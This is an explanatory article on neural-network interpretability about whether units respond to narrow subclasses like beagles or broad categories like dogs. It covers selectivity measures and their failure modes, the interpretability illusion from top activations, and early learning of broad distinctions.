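# How features in trained neural networks become selective for specific properties or for broad categories

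## What it means for part of a network to respond to a breed, a dog or an animal

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the details of those calculations through small corrections over many examples. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find parts that respond to recognisable things like curved edges, floppy ears, dogs or the Titanic. A part's selectivity is the degree to which it responds to inputs with one property and not to other inputs. That property may be as narrow as a dog breed or as broad as animals in general, and it is surprisingly hard to tell which property a part responds to.

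### Layers, units and activations

Each layer of a network computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The smallest part of a layer with its own output is a neuron, or unit. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) explains that a unit takes inputs from several other units and puts out a single number. Typically it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for the input given to the network. A unit is said to "fire" when its activation is high.

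Convolutional image networks run the same units on every patch of the picture, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains. Each unit, also called a channel, therefore produces a grid of activations for each photograph, which researchers usually reduce to its average or maximum. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the units of interest are in the middle of a block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each has one activation per token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one of these MLP units.

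### Why a direction reads like a unit

Take a layer with $n$ units and write down all their activations for an input $x$. The result is a list of $n$ numbers, the vector $\phi(x)$. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this notation to describe what people do when they inspect a unit: they search a collection of images for the ones with the highest value of

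$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. With $e_i$ that sum is simply the activation of unit $i$. But the recipe works just as well with any other list of weights $v$:

$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = v_1\phi_1(x) + v_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + v_n\phi_n(x)$$

A direction is a weighted combination of unit activations. If three units have activations 2, 0.5 and 3, and the weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the combination equals 3.6. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. Whatever a researcher can do with a unit also works for a direction, such as listing its strongest inputs, comparing its response to dogs and to cats, or switching it off. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one unit or along a direction.

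Three studies of image networks together suggest that single units are a good place to look first for a property, though it can also lie elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random directions, which are mixtures of units, on handwritten digits and photographs. Judged by eye, the top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as clearly as those for a unit, which left it unclear whether units deserve special attention. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measures the overlap between the image regions where a unit fires and the regions that show a labelled concept. Randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that a mixture of units replaced each unit, lowered this score significantly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than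 units do.

### Twenty photographs of beagles

Much of the work on image networks uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note in *Zoom In* that a network trained on ImageNet has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, and that it develops many units for dogs and parts of dogs. A broad category such as "dog" is a superclass, and a narrower category inside it, such as "beagle", is a subclass. The terms are relative, so "dog" is also a subclass of "mammal".

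Suppose a researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, sorts them by the activation of one unit, and finds that the top twenty all show beagles. This result has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the unit responds to beagles and little else. It could also respond to dogs in general, but most strongly to beagles. It could respond to patches of brown and white fur, which beagles happen to have. Or it could respond to both beagles and something unrelated, such as the fronts of cars, that didn't appear in the top twenty.

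The dog explanation is plausible because so few images are inspected for each unit. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 generated images, spread evenly over ImageNet's thousand categories, and examined the twenty that most strongly activated each unit. With fifty images per category, the set contains roughly fifty beagles among five thousand dogs. A unit that responded to every dog, but slightly more strongly to beagles, could have only beagles in its top twenty, and the other 4,980 dog images would not be examined.

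*Feature Visualization* describes a real example of the fur explanation, a unit in InceptionV1 (an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet) that at first looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. It looked that way because an artificial image, changed step by step from noise to raise the unit's activation, showed eyes and downward curves. When the procedure had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

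A single unit can also respond to things that seem unrelated. Olah and colleagues describe another InceptionV1 unit that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle property that these share but did not find one. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows a unit for which the images generated to activate it repeatedly came out as a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

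More beagles won't settle the matter, because all four explanations predict a strong response to them. The useful inputs are those on which the predictions differ:

| Further input | Beagle unit | Dog unit | Fur unit | Beagle-and-car unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Labrador | weak | strong | weak | weak |
| Brown and white calf | weak | weak | strong | weak |
| Beagle recoloured black | strong | strong | weak | strong |
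| Front of a car | weak | weak | weak | strong |

In real units, responses vary in strength and may require both the shape of a dog and the right coat. The recoloured beagle is a weaker test than it looks, because a network may well recognise beagles partly by their colouring, in which case recolouring would also weaken the response of a true beagle unit. The calf is better evidence because it has the coat but is not a dog.

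The last column has a deeper problem, which is that nobody knows in advance which unrelated thing to try. For units that respond to curved lines, Olah and colleagues gathered seven kinds of evidence, including artificial images, photographs, drawn curves at many angles and a replica of the unit with weights set by hand. They still could not rule out a second trigger, only say that it would have to be rare or weak. Looking further down the sorted list helps. Dravid and colleagues had an AI model judge whether a unit responded to a single visual feature, based on between two and fifty of the top images. Fewer units passed when the model was given more images, though the results began to level off at around twenty images, so a short list can make a unit seem to respond to a single feature when it doesn't.

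### When cats and dogs are one thing

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent property, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A monosemantic unit can respond to inputs that look different, as long as they share that property. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and right along separate paths, and then joins the two paths in units that respond to either.

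Whether a unit responds to "one" thing depends on how broad the categories are. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. Similarly, the dog unit in the running example covers a single superclass or a hundred breeds. If categories could be arbitrarily broad, the distinction would be empty, because any two things share some category (cats and cars are both "physical objects").

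The choice of level is limited, however, because a category has to fit the inputs that do not activate a unit as well as those that do. If a unit responds to cats and dogs but not to horses or mice, "mammal" is a poor description of it. "Common household pets" might be better, and could be tested with images of rabbits.

Some researchers start with what a unit does. Tigges and colleagues argue that inputs that look unrelated may share a regularity that is visible only once one knows what computation they support, so they group a unit's firings by their role in the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from a language model. One unit fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the unit pushes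 the model towards the word "John".

This ambiguity affects any count of monosemantic units. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of polysemantic units. Cammarata estimates that in one large language model about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or the negative side of a unit's activation) have one main job, and adds that the figure depends on what one counts as one thing and on how far down into the weak activations one looks. The unit for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. One could say that it responds to a broad category, and most strongly to the Titanic, or that it is specific to the Titanic and responds weakly to a few related things. The percentage depends on which description one accepts.

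### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, one unit stands for beagles, and its activation alone shows whether a beagle is present. In a distributed code, many units represent the property together, and each of them also helps to represent many other properties. The layer may then have no beagle unit, even though a direction in its activation space still separates beagles from everything else. Single units in such a layer often look polysemantic, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as a main reason to prefer directions to units. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

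Neuroscientists argued earlier about whether the brain has cells that each respond to one particular person. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin made up a story about a surgeon who cured a man's obsession with his mother by removing the several thousand brain cells that responded to her, then moved on to grandmother cells. The story was a joke, but "grandmother cell" became shorthand for an idea that few wanted to defend, although Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar in 1967. In 2005, a team including Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried reported recordings from epilepsy patients in which single cells fired for particular celebrities. One cell responded to both pictures of Halle Berry and her name. But the team could record only a few cells and show a limited number of faces, so other cells might have responded to Berry, and the same cell might have responded to other people.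 The researchers took the result as evidence for a sparse code, in which few cells are active for each person, rather than for grandmother cells. Later work on macaques suggested a distributed code for faces, in which each cell tracked one dimension along which faces vary and about 200 cells together could identify any face.

The dispute continues for artificial networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that in AlexNet single units explain less, and less clearly, than the directions along which activations vary most. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that units in language models are as sparse a basis as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions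 from a large set.) A sparse basis can still involve many units. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their units but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. These results bear on whether a unit is the right thing to ask about, but none of them decides whether a given unit stands for a breed or for dogs.

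The twenty beagles leave several questions open. How selective is the unit, counting the beagles it misses and the other things that activate it? Does it respond to the breed or to the coat? If it is a dog unit, is that because training picks up broad differences before fine ones, or because the labels never separated the breeds? Would the network recognise beagles just as well without it? If the unit responds to both beagles and cars, does the same layer contain a direction that represents only beagles, and can any method find it?

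## How selectivity is measured, and how measures mislead

Every measure of selectivity compares a unit's activations on a set of test inputs with labels that record which of those inputs have a given property, usually as 1 for yes and 0 for no. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) rewrote 19 published methods for checking descriptions of units as comparisons of this kind. The methods differed in where the labels came from, how the inputs were chosen and divided, and which formula compared the activations with the labels.

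The same unit can look highly selective for beagles under one selectivity formula and score near zero under another. Some of the most common formulas are weak at distinguishing units selective for one breed from units selective for dogs in general.

### Counting hits and false alarms

The simplest formulas turn each activation into a yes or a no. Pick a threshold. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate the unit above it, let $C$ be the set of inputs with the property, and write $|A|$ for the number of inputs in $A$. Then

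$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

where $A \cap C$ is the set of inputs that are in both. Precision is the share of the inputs activating the unit that have the property. Recall is the share of the inputs with the property that activate the unit.

The unit whose top twenty images, out of 50,000, all showed beagles has a precision of 1 for "beagle" when the threshold is just below the twentieth image. Its precision is also 1 for "dog" and "animal", because every beagle is both. Its recall is 0.4 for "beagle" (20 of about 50) and 0.004 for "dog" (20 of about 5,000). These recall values depend more on the threshold than on the unit, because even a perfect beagle detector can't find more than 20 beagles in 20 images.

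Several formulas penalise both kinds of error at once. Intersection over union (IoU), which Network Dissection applied to image regions, divides the overlap of the two sets by everything that is in either. The F1 score is a close relative that always ranks labels in the same order:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|} \qquad\qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap C|}{|A| + |C|}$$

Informedness comes from the study of signal detection. It takes the recall and subtracts the share of inputs without the property that activate the unit anyway:

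$$\text{informedness} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|} - \frac{|A \setminus C|}{|\text{not } C|}$$

Here $A \setminus C$ is the set of inputs that activate the unit but lack the property. A unit that fires equally often on inputs with and without the property scores 0, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Correlation needs no threshold. If $a_i$ is the activation for input $i$, $c_i$ is its label, and there are $n$ inputs, then

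$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages of the two lists and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are their standard deviations, a measure of how widely the values spread. The result is 1 if the activation rises and falls exactly with the label, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

### A dog unit that passes for a beagle unit

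Another threshold-free formula compares average activations. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed it from neuroscience. They computed a unit's mean activation for each class, took the highest of these means, $\mu_{\max}$, and compared it with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{class selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

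The index is also called class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS). It is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for all classes, and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

Now suppose that a test set has 1,000 equally common classes, of which 100 are dog breeds, and that a unit puts out exactly 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. This unit is blind to breed. Its mean activation for beagles is 1. Among the other 999 classes, 99 are breeds with a mean of 1 and 900 are other things with a mean of 0, so their average is 99/999, or about 0.099. The index for beagles is therefore

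$$\frac{1 - 0.099}{1 + 0.099} = \frac{900}{1098} \approx 0.82$$

That value suggests strong selectivity for beagles, even though the unit responds equally to beagles and poodles. It is high because the index averages the unit's responses to the other 99 breeds with its zero responses to 900 other classes. In general, a unit that responds equally to $m$ out of $N$ classes, and not at all to the rest, has an index of $(N-m)/(N+m-2)$, which is close to 1 when $m$ is small compared with $N$.

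The table gives the other measures for the same unit, with any activation above zero counted as firing. The last column is for a unit that outputs 1 for beagles and one class of car, and 0 for everything else.

| Measure | Dog unit scored for "beagle" | Dog unit scored for "dog" | Beagle-and-car unit scored for "beagle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intersection over union | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
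| F1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Informedness | 0.90 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Correlation | 0.095 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | 1 | 0.998 |

Precision, intersection over union, F1 and correlation all clearly show that "beagle" is a poor label for the dog unit. Recall, informedness and the class selectivity index barely penalize the label. They penalize it even less for the beagle-and-car unit, which has an almost perfect class selectivity index even though half of what activates it is cars.

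The index can also give the same score to a unit that carries no information about breed and to one that identifies a breed perfectly. A unit that outputs 1 for beagles and 0.099 for every other image, whether of a poodle or a teapot, has the same index of 0.82, but it separates beagles from everything else without error.

The index can mislead in other ways. A unit that fires for one beagle in a thousand and for nothing else has an index of 1, because the formula divides by the size of the response. Adding a constant background activation of 1 to the dog unit would lower its index from 0.82 to 0.29 without changing what it distinguishes. The limits of 0 and 1 also hold only if mean activations are never negative. The common step of replacing negative values with zero ensures this, but units in many language models can have negative activations.

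Morcos and colleagues also acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, the amount by which knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. When they trained networks with batch normalisation, a step that keeps each unit's activations in a standard range, class selectivity went down but mutual information went up. Someone who looked only at the index would have concluded that the units had become less informative about classes.

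The index remains popular partly because it needs no threshold and changes smoothly with the activations, so training can raise or lower it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used it this way in *Selectivity considered harmful*, and repeated the caution about units with some information on many classes.

### Comparing a breed with its siblings

If the question is whether a unit separates beagles from other dogs, the teapots are a distraction. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, leave them out. For a subclass $C$ inside a superclass $S$, their index for a single unit is

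$$\frac{\mu_{C} - \mu_{S \setminus C}}{\sigma_{C} + \sigma_{S \setminus C}}$$

The numerator is the unit's mean activation for beagles minus its mean for all other dogs. The denominator is the sum of the two groups' standard deviations, so a given difference counts for more when each group's activations lie close together. A value of 2 means a threshold can lie two standard deviations below the beagle mean and two above the mean of the other dogs. If both groups follow a bell curve, about 98 percent of each falls on the correct side.

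For the breed-blind dog unit, the difference in means is 0. Without noise, the index is undefined because the unit doesn't vary among dogs, so the denominator is also 0. With any noise in the activations, the index is 0, apart from chance differences in the sample. The same unit scored 0.82 on the other formula, but 0 is the right answer to the question about breeds.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer use the values before the step that removes negative numbers, so small differences below zero also count. To describe a whole network, they average the index over the few units that score highest for each subclass, then take the median over subclasses. They use only the top units because they expect most units to be irrelevant to any given subclass. They designed the measure to test whether a network trained only on broad labels also learns the subclasses.

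The index can also mislead, because it ignores responses to anything outside the superclass. The beagle-and-car unit scores very well because cars are not dogs and are left out of the calculation. A unit that responds to brown and white fur would also score well if few other breeds have that coat. The index can show that a unit responds differently to beagles than to other dogs, but showing that it responds only to beagles requires a second measure over all inputs.

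It also requires breed labels. For data without them, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer divide the standard deviation of a unit's values within one class by the standard deviation over the whole dataset. The breed-blind unit gets 0 for the class "dog", because all dogs produce the same value. A unit that fires only for beagles gets about 3.1, because its values vary more among dogs than among images in general. A high ratio shows that the unit distinguishes some dogs from others, but the difference could equally be breed, pose or a grassy background.

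### Rare classes and the Monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that popular measures overstate selectivity. They compared measures on AlexNet using 721,536 photographs. One unit, fc6.1199, had a precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed a Monarch. But the full set included 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so the other 1,182 were outside the top 60.

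The low recall is weak evidence against the unit, because even a perfect Monarch detector, cut off at its top 60 images, would find only 60 of the 1,241, giving it the same recall of about 5 percent. The example does show that precision over a short list is a bad measure, because it ignores the other 721,476 images. But only lowering the threshold can show whether the unit responds to the remaining butterflies.

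At a lower threshold, the complaint is the opposite. The paper gives an informedness of 0.91 for Monarchs and a false alarm rate above 99 percent. These figures are compatible because the paper's false alarm rate is the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs, or 1 minus the precision. In signal detection, "false alarm rate" usually means the share of non-Monarchs that activate the unit, which informedness already takes into account.

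The gap between the two comes mostly from the rarity of the class. Since recall cannot exceed 1, an informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9 percent of the other images activate the unit. There are 720,295 other images, about 580 for every Monarch, and 9 percent of them is nearly 65,000. Even if all 1,241 Monarchs are above the threshold, they make up only 1.9 percent of what is there, and the other 98.1 percent are false alarms. (The reported figure is slightly higher than this maximum, so the two published numbers don't quite fit together, but the difference is small.) Keep the unit and the threshold the same, and change only how common Monarchs are:

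| Other images per Monarch | Share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 percent |
| 9 | 45 percent |
| 99 | 90 percent |
| 580 | 98 percent |

With equal numbers of Monarch and other images, the same unit would have a false alarm share of 8 percent and would look like a fairly good detector. To reduce the share to 50 percent in the actual data, a unit that detects every Monarch would have to exceed the threshold on only about 0.17 percent of other images.

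The false alarms still matter. If the aim is to conclude from one unit's activity that a Monarch is present, the frequencies in the data matter, and a unit that is wrong 98 times out of 100 is useless by itself. Gale and colleagues also found poor hit rates and many false alarms for units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors. They concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. If "detector" is meant that strictly, their evidence supports the conclusion for the units they examined. It is weaker evidence against selectivity. Under the most generous reading, the butterfly unit's activity raises the odds of a Monarch about elevenfold, from 1 in 580 to roughly 1 in 52.

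No single rate can distinguish a unit that represents a broad category from one that is unselective, so it matters which images make up the false alarms. The breed-blind dog unit has almost the same profile for beagles as this unit has for Monarchs, with an informedness of 0.90 and 99 percent of the images that activate it showing something else. Those other images all show dogs, so they count as false alarms only because the label "beagle" is too narrow. If the butterfly unit's 65,000 false alarms were mainly other insects, the natural conclusion would be that it also represents a broader category, whereas a mixture of insects, furniture and food would suggest that it is unselective.

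### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues approached the problem from the side of the label. Given a unit, which formulas give the highest score to the right label, rather than to one that covers too little or too much? They begin with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires for the dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet". They use the names precision and recall the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Converted to the usual sense, their scores are:

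| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a feature fires on every pet and nothing else, its precision is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so precision does not penalize a label that is too broad. Its recall is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so recall does not penalize a label that is too narrow. Of the three measures, only intersection over union gives "pet" a higher score than all the other labels.

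Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that don't depend on any particular animals. The missing-labels test removes a unit's correct label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the correct label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. They required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90 percent of cases.

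The arithmetic is easy to follow for an ideal unit that puts out 1 for exactly one input in a thousand and 0 for the rest:

| Measure | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Informedness | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
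| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy here is the share of all inputs on which the unit and the label agree. It barely changes in either test, because at least 998 of every thousand inputs have neither the label nor any activation. Informedness barely changes in only one of the tests, the one where half the labels are missing. The inputs that lost their labels become false alarms, but the formula divides them by all the inputs without the label, which are now 999.5 in every thousand. The error is hard to see because the unit rarely fires. If it fired for half of all inputs, losing half the labels would lower informedness from 1 to 0.67. The class selectivity index, when used to compare a label with everything else, misses both errors. It misses the second because it divides by the size of the response, so a unit that fires for only half of the labelled inputs,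 and for nothing else, still gets 1.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on 18 measures, with simulated units of this kind and with real units from image and language models. Five passed: correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity (correlation without first subtracting the averages) and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. Two were borderline, and the other eleven failed.

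Recall is one of the measures that fail the missing-labels test and so don't rule out labels that are too narrow. Its score fell for only 46 percent of the real units when half the labels were removed. Other measures that fail include a rescaled form of informedness (64 percent), the difference between mean activations with and without the property, which is the numerator of the class selectivity index (60 percent), and the probability that a random input with the property activates the unit more than a random one without it (53 percent). These formulas are natural choices when one thinks of the unit as a detector of the property, which may be why they are so common.

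Precision is the main example of a measure that fails to detect when labels are too broad. Its score fell for none of the real units in the extra-labels test. This is a serious problem for the many studies in which people judge whether a description fits a unit's strongest inputs, because the fraction that fits is precision. Accuracy and rank correlation failed both tests, again because the large majority of inputs have neither the label nor a strong activation.

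Real categories are not random subsets of each other, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. They replaced the random changes with each class's actual superclass or subclass, and the measures that passed before passed again. The same reasoning applies to units with several unrelated triggers. "Beagle" is too narrow a label for a unit that also responds to cars, and a measure that is insensitive to missing labels will fail to detect the response to cars.

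Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but it depends on a unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, it almost completely stopped matching units with their known concepts, while the other measures were unaffected. A measure that fails the tests can still work in practice. In a separate experiment, the researchers took units with a known correct label and scored how well each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Most of the units came from the final layer, where training ties each unit to a class. Correlation scored highest, with 0.88 out of 1. Intersection over union got 0.81, but so did the rescaled informedness, and recall got 0.80. Precision got 0.67. So the measures that favour narrow labels usually found the right one when the main competitors were unrelated classes. Their weakness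 matters most when the candidates are a category and its own members, as with dogs and beagles.

### Scores that depend on the list of labels, and scores that use none

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) instead computes the mutual information between a unit and every concept on a list, and defines the unit's selectivity for one concept as that concept's share of the total. The paper applies this measure to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using data on emergency patients and diagnostic codes at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest code, R, covers signs and symptoms, R57 is shock, and R570 is cardiogenic shock.

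Comparing selectivity between broad and narrow concepts is difficult because the share depends on the number of concepts in the list, as Knauer and colleagues point out. They had 24 broad concepts and 354 narrow ones, so a unit equally associated with every concept would have a selectivity of about 4 percent for each broad concept and 0.3 percent for each narrow one. Their results split into two clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad concepts, but this is expected from the difference in list length and is not evidence that units prefer broad concepts.

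Comparisons within a level are safer. One of Knauer and colleagues' units responded to a group of electrolyte disorders, and its mutual information with that group was 0.12 higher than with the neighbouring code for volume depletion. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer make the same sibling comparison for subclasses. Knauer and colleagues also shuffled the labels many times to see what values chance alone would produce. This check matters when one searches thousands of pairs of units and concepts for the highest scores. Fewer than 1 percent of the units passed it for any concept.

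Measures without labels avoid the choice of level altogether. Dravid and colleagues wanted a single yardstick for image models and language models, which have no labels in common, and used excess kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of a value's distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3:

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(a-\bar a)^4\big]}{\sigma_a^4} - 3$$

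It is 0 for a bell curve and large for a unit that is nearly always quiet and occasionally very active. Earlier work had proposed that monosemantic units should behave this way.

Kurtosis measures how rarely a unit is strongly active. A unit selective for one narrow property will often have a high value, but so will a unit that responds to two unrelated narrow properties. In the set of 1,000 classes, a unit that outputs 1 for beagles and 0 otherwise has an excess kurtosis of about 995. A unit that responds equally to all dog breeds has about 5, and one that responds to beagles and one class of car has about 495. The beagle-and-car unit therefore looks far more selective than the dog unit, even though only the dog unit responds to a coherent category.

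### What the strongest inputs leave out

Each of these formulas gives different answers on different test sets, and the problem is worst when the test uses only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found an example in BERT, an early transformer language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated unit 221 of the final layer were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the unit's top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

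Each list looked coherent, and the unit was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people inspect top-ten lists without telling them which lists were random sentences. Both people found a pattern in 80 percent of the lists for units, 82 percent of those for random directions and 14 percent of those made of random sentences. Across four collections of text, each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

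They trace the illusion to three sources. The collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different region for each collection. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so those furthest sentences tend to share a theme. And the people who judge the lists sometimes make mistakes. A unit's top inputs can therefore share a theme that the unit doesn't represent at all. This problem is more serious than the one in the beagle example, where the unit did at least respond to dogs. Testing on several datasets helps to expose the illusion, as does looking at weaker activations, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng regard as the other half of the problem.

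Some formulas build the top of the list into the definition. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, also call their measure a class selectivity index, but it has little to do with the one from Morcos and colleagues. They take the $N$ images that most strongly activate a unit, at most 100 of them, and count the smallest number of classes, $M$, that together account for a fixed share of the activation. The index is

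$$\frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

If the top 100 images for a dog unit each show a different breed, and the fixed share is 80 percent, then $M$ is about 80 and the index is 0.2. If the unit responds very slightly more to beagles than to other dogs, and the dataset has enough beagles, all 100 images are beagles and the index rises to 1, even though the response to other dogs has hardly changed. Both versions of the unit score about 0.82 on the other index of the same name.

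Adding random inputs to those that activate a unit most strongly can still leave an overly broad label undetected. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used an even mix of the two to score descriptions of units in language models. Even correlation, which otherwise passes both label tests, is less reliable on such a mix. For example, a unit that responds only to beagles might be labeled "dog". Over all 1,000 classes, the correlation between the label and the unit's response is only 0.095, because the label also covers 99 breeds that don't activate the unit. In a sample of 25 beagle images and 25 random ones, the correlation is about 0.9, because only two or three of the random images show the other dogs that would reveal the mistake.

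Generated images cause the reverse problem. Some researchers generate pictures of, say, beagles, count those as the positives and treat an existing dataset as the negatives, although it contains beagles too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng note that because some labels are therefore missing from the start, such studies mostly choose measures that missing labels barely affect. These measures also fail to rule out feature labels that are too narrow.

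The straightforward solution is to check the label on every input, but this is expensive and error-prone. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that paying three raters per image would cost about $600 for one label on one unit. In a trial with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. For a class with 50 images among 50,000, that error rate produces about 6,500 mistaken yeses and only 43 or 44 correct ones, which would make even a perfect description of a narrow unit appear very inaccurate.

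To cut the cost, they showed raters mainly images that strongly activated the unit and that a separate image model scored as likely to match the label. They then weighted each answer to correct for the uneven sampling, which the half-and-half method does not do. To reduce the effect of errors, they combined the raters' answers with the image model's estimate. The price fell to 72 cents for each pair of unit and label.

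They used this procedure to test five automatic methods for describing units, on 100 random units from a late layer of each of two image classifiers. The best method's one-concept descriptions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the units' activations, and the other four methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. A correlation of 0.19 means that the description accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in a unit's activation, though the raters' remaining errors probably lower the figure somewhat.

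The researchers again attribute part of the gap between methods to reliance on the strongest inputs. Descriptions based on the top images tend to be too specific to fit the weaker activations, while the winning method fits its description to the whole range. It can also combine several concepts with different weights, such as a large weight on "dog" and a smaller one on "cat". In an automated version of the test, without human raters, combining concepts raised the average correlation for one of the classifiers from 0.30 to 0.35, which still accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation.

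## Why training often separates broad groups before their members

Neural networks often learn to tell dogs from vehicles before they learn to tell beagles from poodles. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Simulated networks had reproduced this order for years before Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived it mathematically in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. That network first learns the strongest patterns in how items and properties go together in the training data, and the patterns that separate broad groups are usually stronger than those that separate their members.

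### A network simple enough to solve

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its properties, such as moving and flying. Every item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input suggests that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak. One table of weights, $W^1$, turns the input $x$ into the activations of a hidden layer, and another, $W^2$, turns those into predicted properties:

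$$\hat y = W^2 W^1 x$$

The network is linear, meaning it has no step such as replacing negative values with zero, so it can compute only what a single table of weights could. But it learns differently from a single table, because the corrections to each layer depend on the weights in the other layer.

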